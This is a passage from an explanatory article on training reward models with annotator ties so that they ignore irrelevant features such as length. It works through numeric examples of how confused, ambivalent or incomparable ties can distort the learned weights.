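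The two-feature example shows where that limit lies. Suppose an annotator unknowingly counts each extra unit of length as 0.2 points of correctness. The annotator will then call two responses equal when the longer one is slightly worse. The margin on these ties is zero when b, the weight on length, is a fifth of a, the weight on correctness, so the ties pull b towards a fifth of a rather than towards zero. That is still better than strict training, which left b at a third of a. If the annotator counted each unit of length as more than a third of a point of correctness, the ties would make the model's bias worse.

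Moya and colleagues agree that small, artificial tests can't show whether the method works in real systems. They want to test it with larger models, natural preference data, and problems such as flattery and apparent success. The emoji experiment is closer to real conditions because it uses real responses, but the researchers still added the irrelevant feature themselves.

### When a human tie teaches the wrong lesson

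In the hotel experiment, a formula guaranteed that every tie was real. Thornley and colleagues suggest that companies could instead let annotators rate two responses as about equally good, and suspect that some companies already collect such answers and discard them. But people give neutral answers for many reasons, and tie training treats every such answer as evidence that the differences between the responses don't matter.

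Suppose the ties in the two-feature example come from annotators who couldn't follow the question. In each tied pair, one response is two points more correct and the lengths are the same. If these ties make up a quarter of the data, the weight on correctness falls from 0.75 to 0.56, and the weight on length rises from 0.25 to 0.44. The model relies more on length because the ties make correctness look like a poor guide to preference. If only half the ties are of this kind, and the rest are true ties between responses whose lengths differ by 3, the weights on correctness and length both fall, to 0.68 and 0.13.

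Hidden "don't know" answers, which made up most of the middle answers in the British polls, would therefore be a serious problem for tie training. Annotators comparing two chatbot replies may hide them less often, but nobody has measured this in that setting.

Ambivalence causes a different error. A single tie of this kind teaches the model an exact tradeoff, as in the medical example above, but several together can cause a larger error. Suppose one response is a point more useful, and an annotator is torn and marks a tie both when the other is one point safer and when it is two points safer. The model can fit both ties only by giving no weight to either quality, even if the annotator cares a great deal about both.

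Incomparability leads to the same result, as the small-improvement test shows. If a person is neutral between two responses and stays neutral after one becomes slightly clearer, both comparisons enter the data as ties. The model can bring both margins to zero only by giving the added clarity no value, although the person would say it made that response better.

Moya and colleagues show that tie training tolerates some inequality. They simulated near-ties in which the typical gap in relevant features was about a third of that in an ordinary pair, while the irrelevant features varied much more. The irrelevant weights still fell sharply, and the relevant ones still moved towards their correct values. The hotel ties were also only approximately equal. (The paper describes the neural network's ties both as near-ties and as exact copies with the irrelevant features flipped, so that experiment is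 less clear evidence.)

This covers an annotator who overlooks a small difference in quality, as long as these mistakes are as likely to favour one kind of response as another. It doesn't cover people who don't understand the question, because the gap in quality may be large. It also doesn't cover ambivalence, where large differences favour opposite responses, or a shared bias towards length, where the errors all favour longer responses. Moya and colleagues leave open how much inequality the method can tolerate.

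Choosing ties by their margins could make bad ties more damaging. If an annotator ticks "equal" because they can't understand either drug answer, a model that has correctly learned to prefer the accurate one will have a large margin on that pair. The selection rule would pick the pair as one of the most useful ties, and training on it would teach the model to abandon a correct judgement. This couldn't happen in the experiments, because the researchers built every tie to be equal. When human annotators mark the ties, a large margin is a good reason to have a second person check the pair before it is used.

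Tie training suits some neutral answers, such as the view that a driverless car should ignore gender. Balanced labels on pairs that differ only in gender would push the model's weight on gender towards zero, while other comparisons would set its weight on the number of lives. The person has said which difference to ignore, so the developer doesn't have to guess it from a ticked box.

For chatbot responses, developers can get closer to this by making the pairs themselves. Thornley and colleagues suggest asking a model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check that the quality stayed the same. Checking an edited copy should be easier than comparing two unrelated answers, but the checker still has to know what matters. In the hotel experiment, for example, the age of the building and the tier of the hotel chain counted as irrelevant,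 though many travellers care about both.
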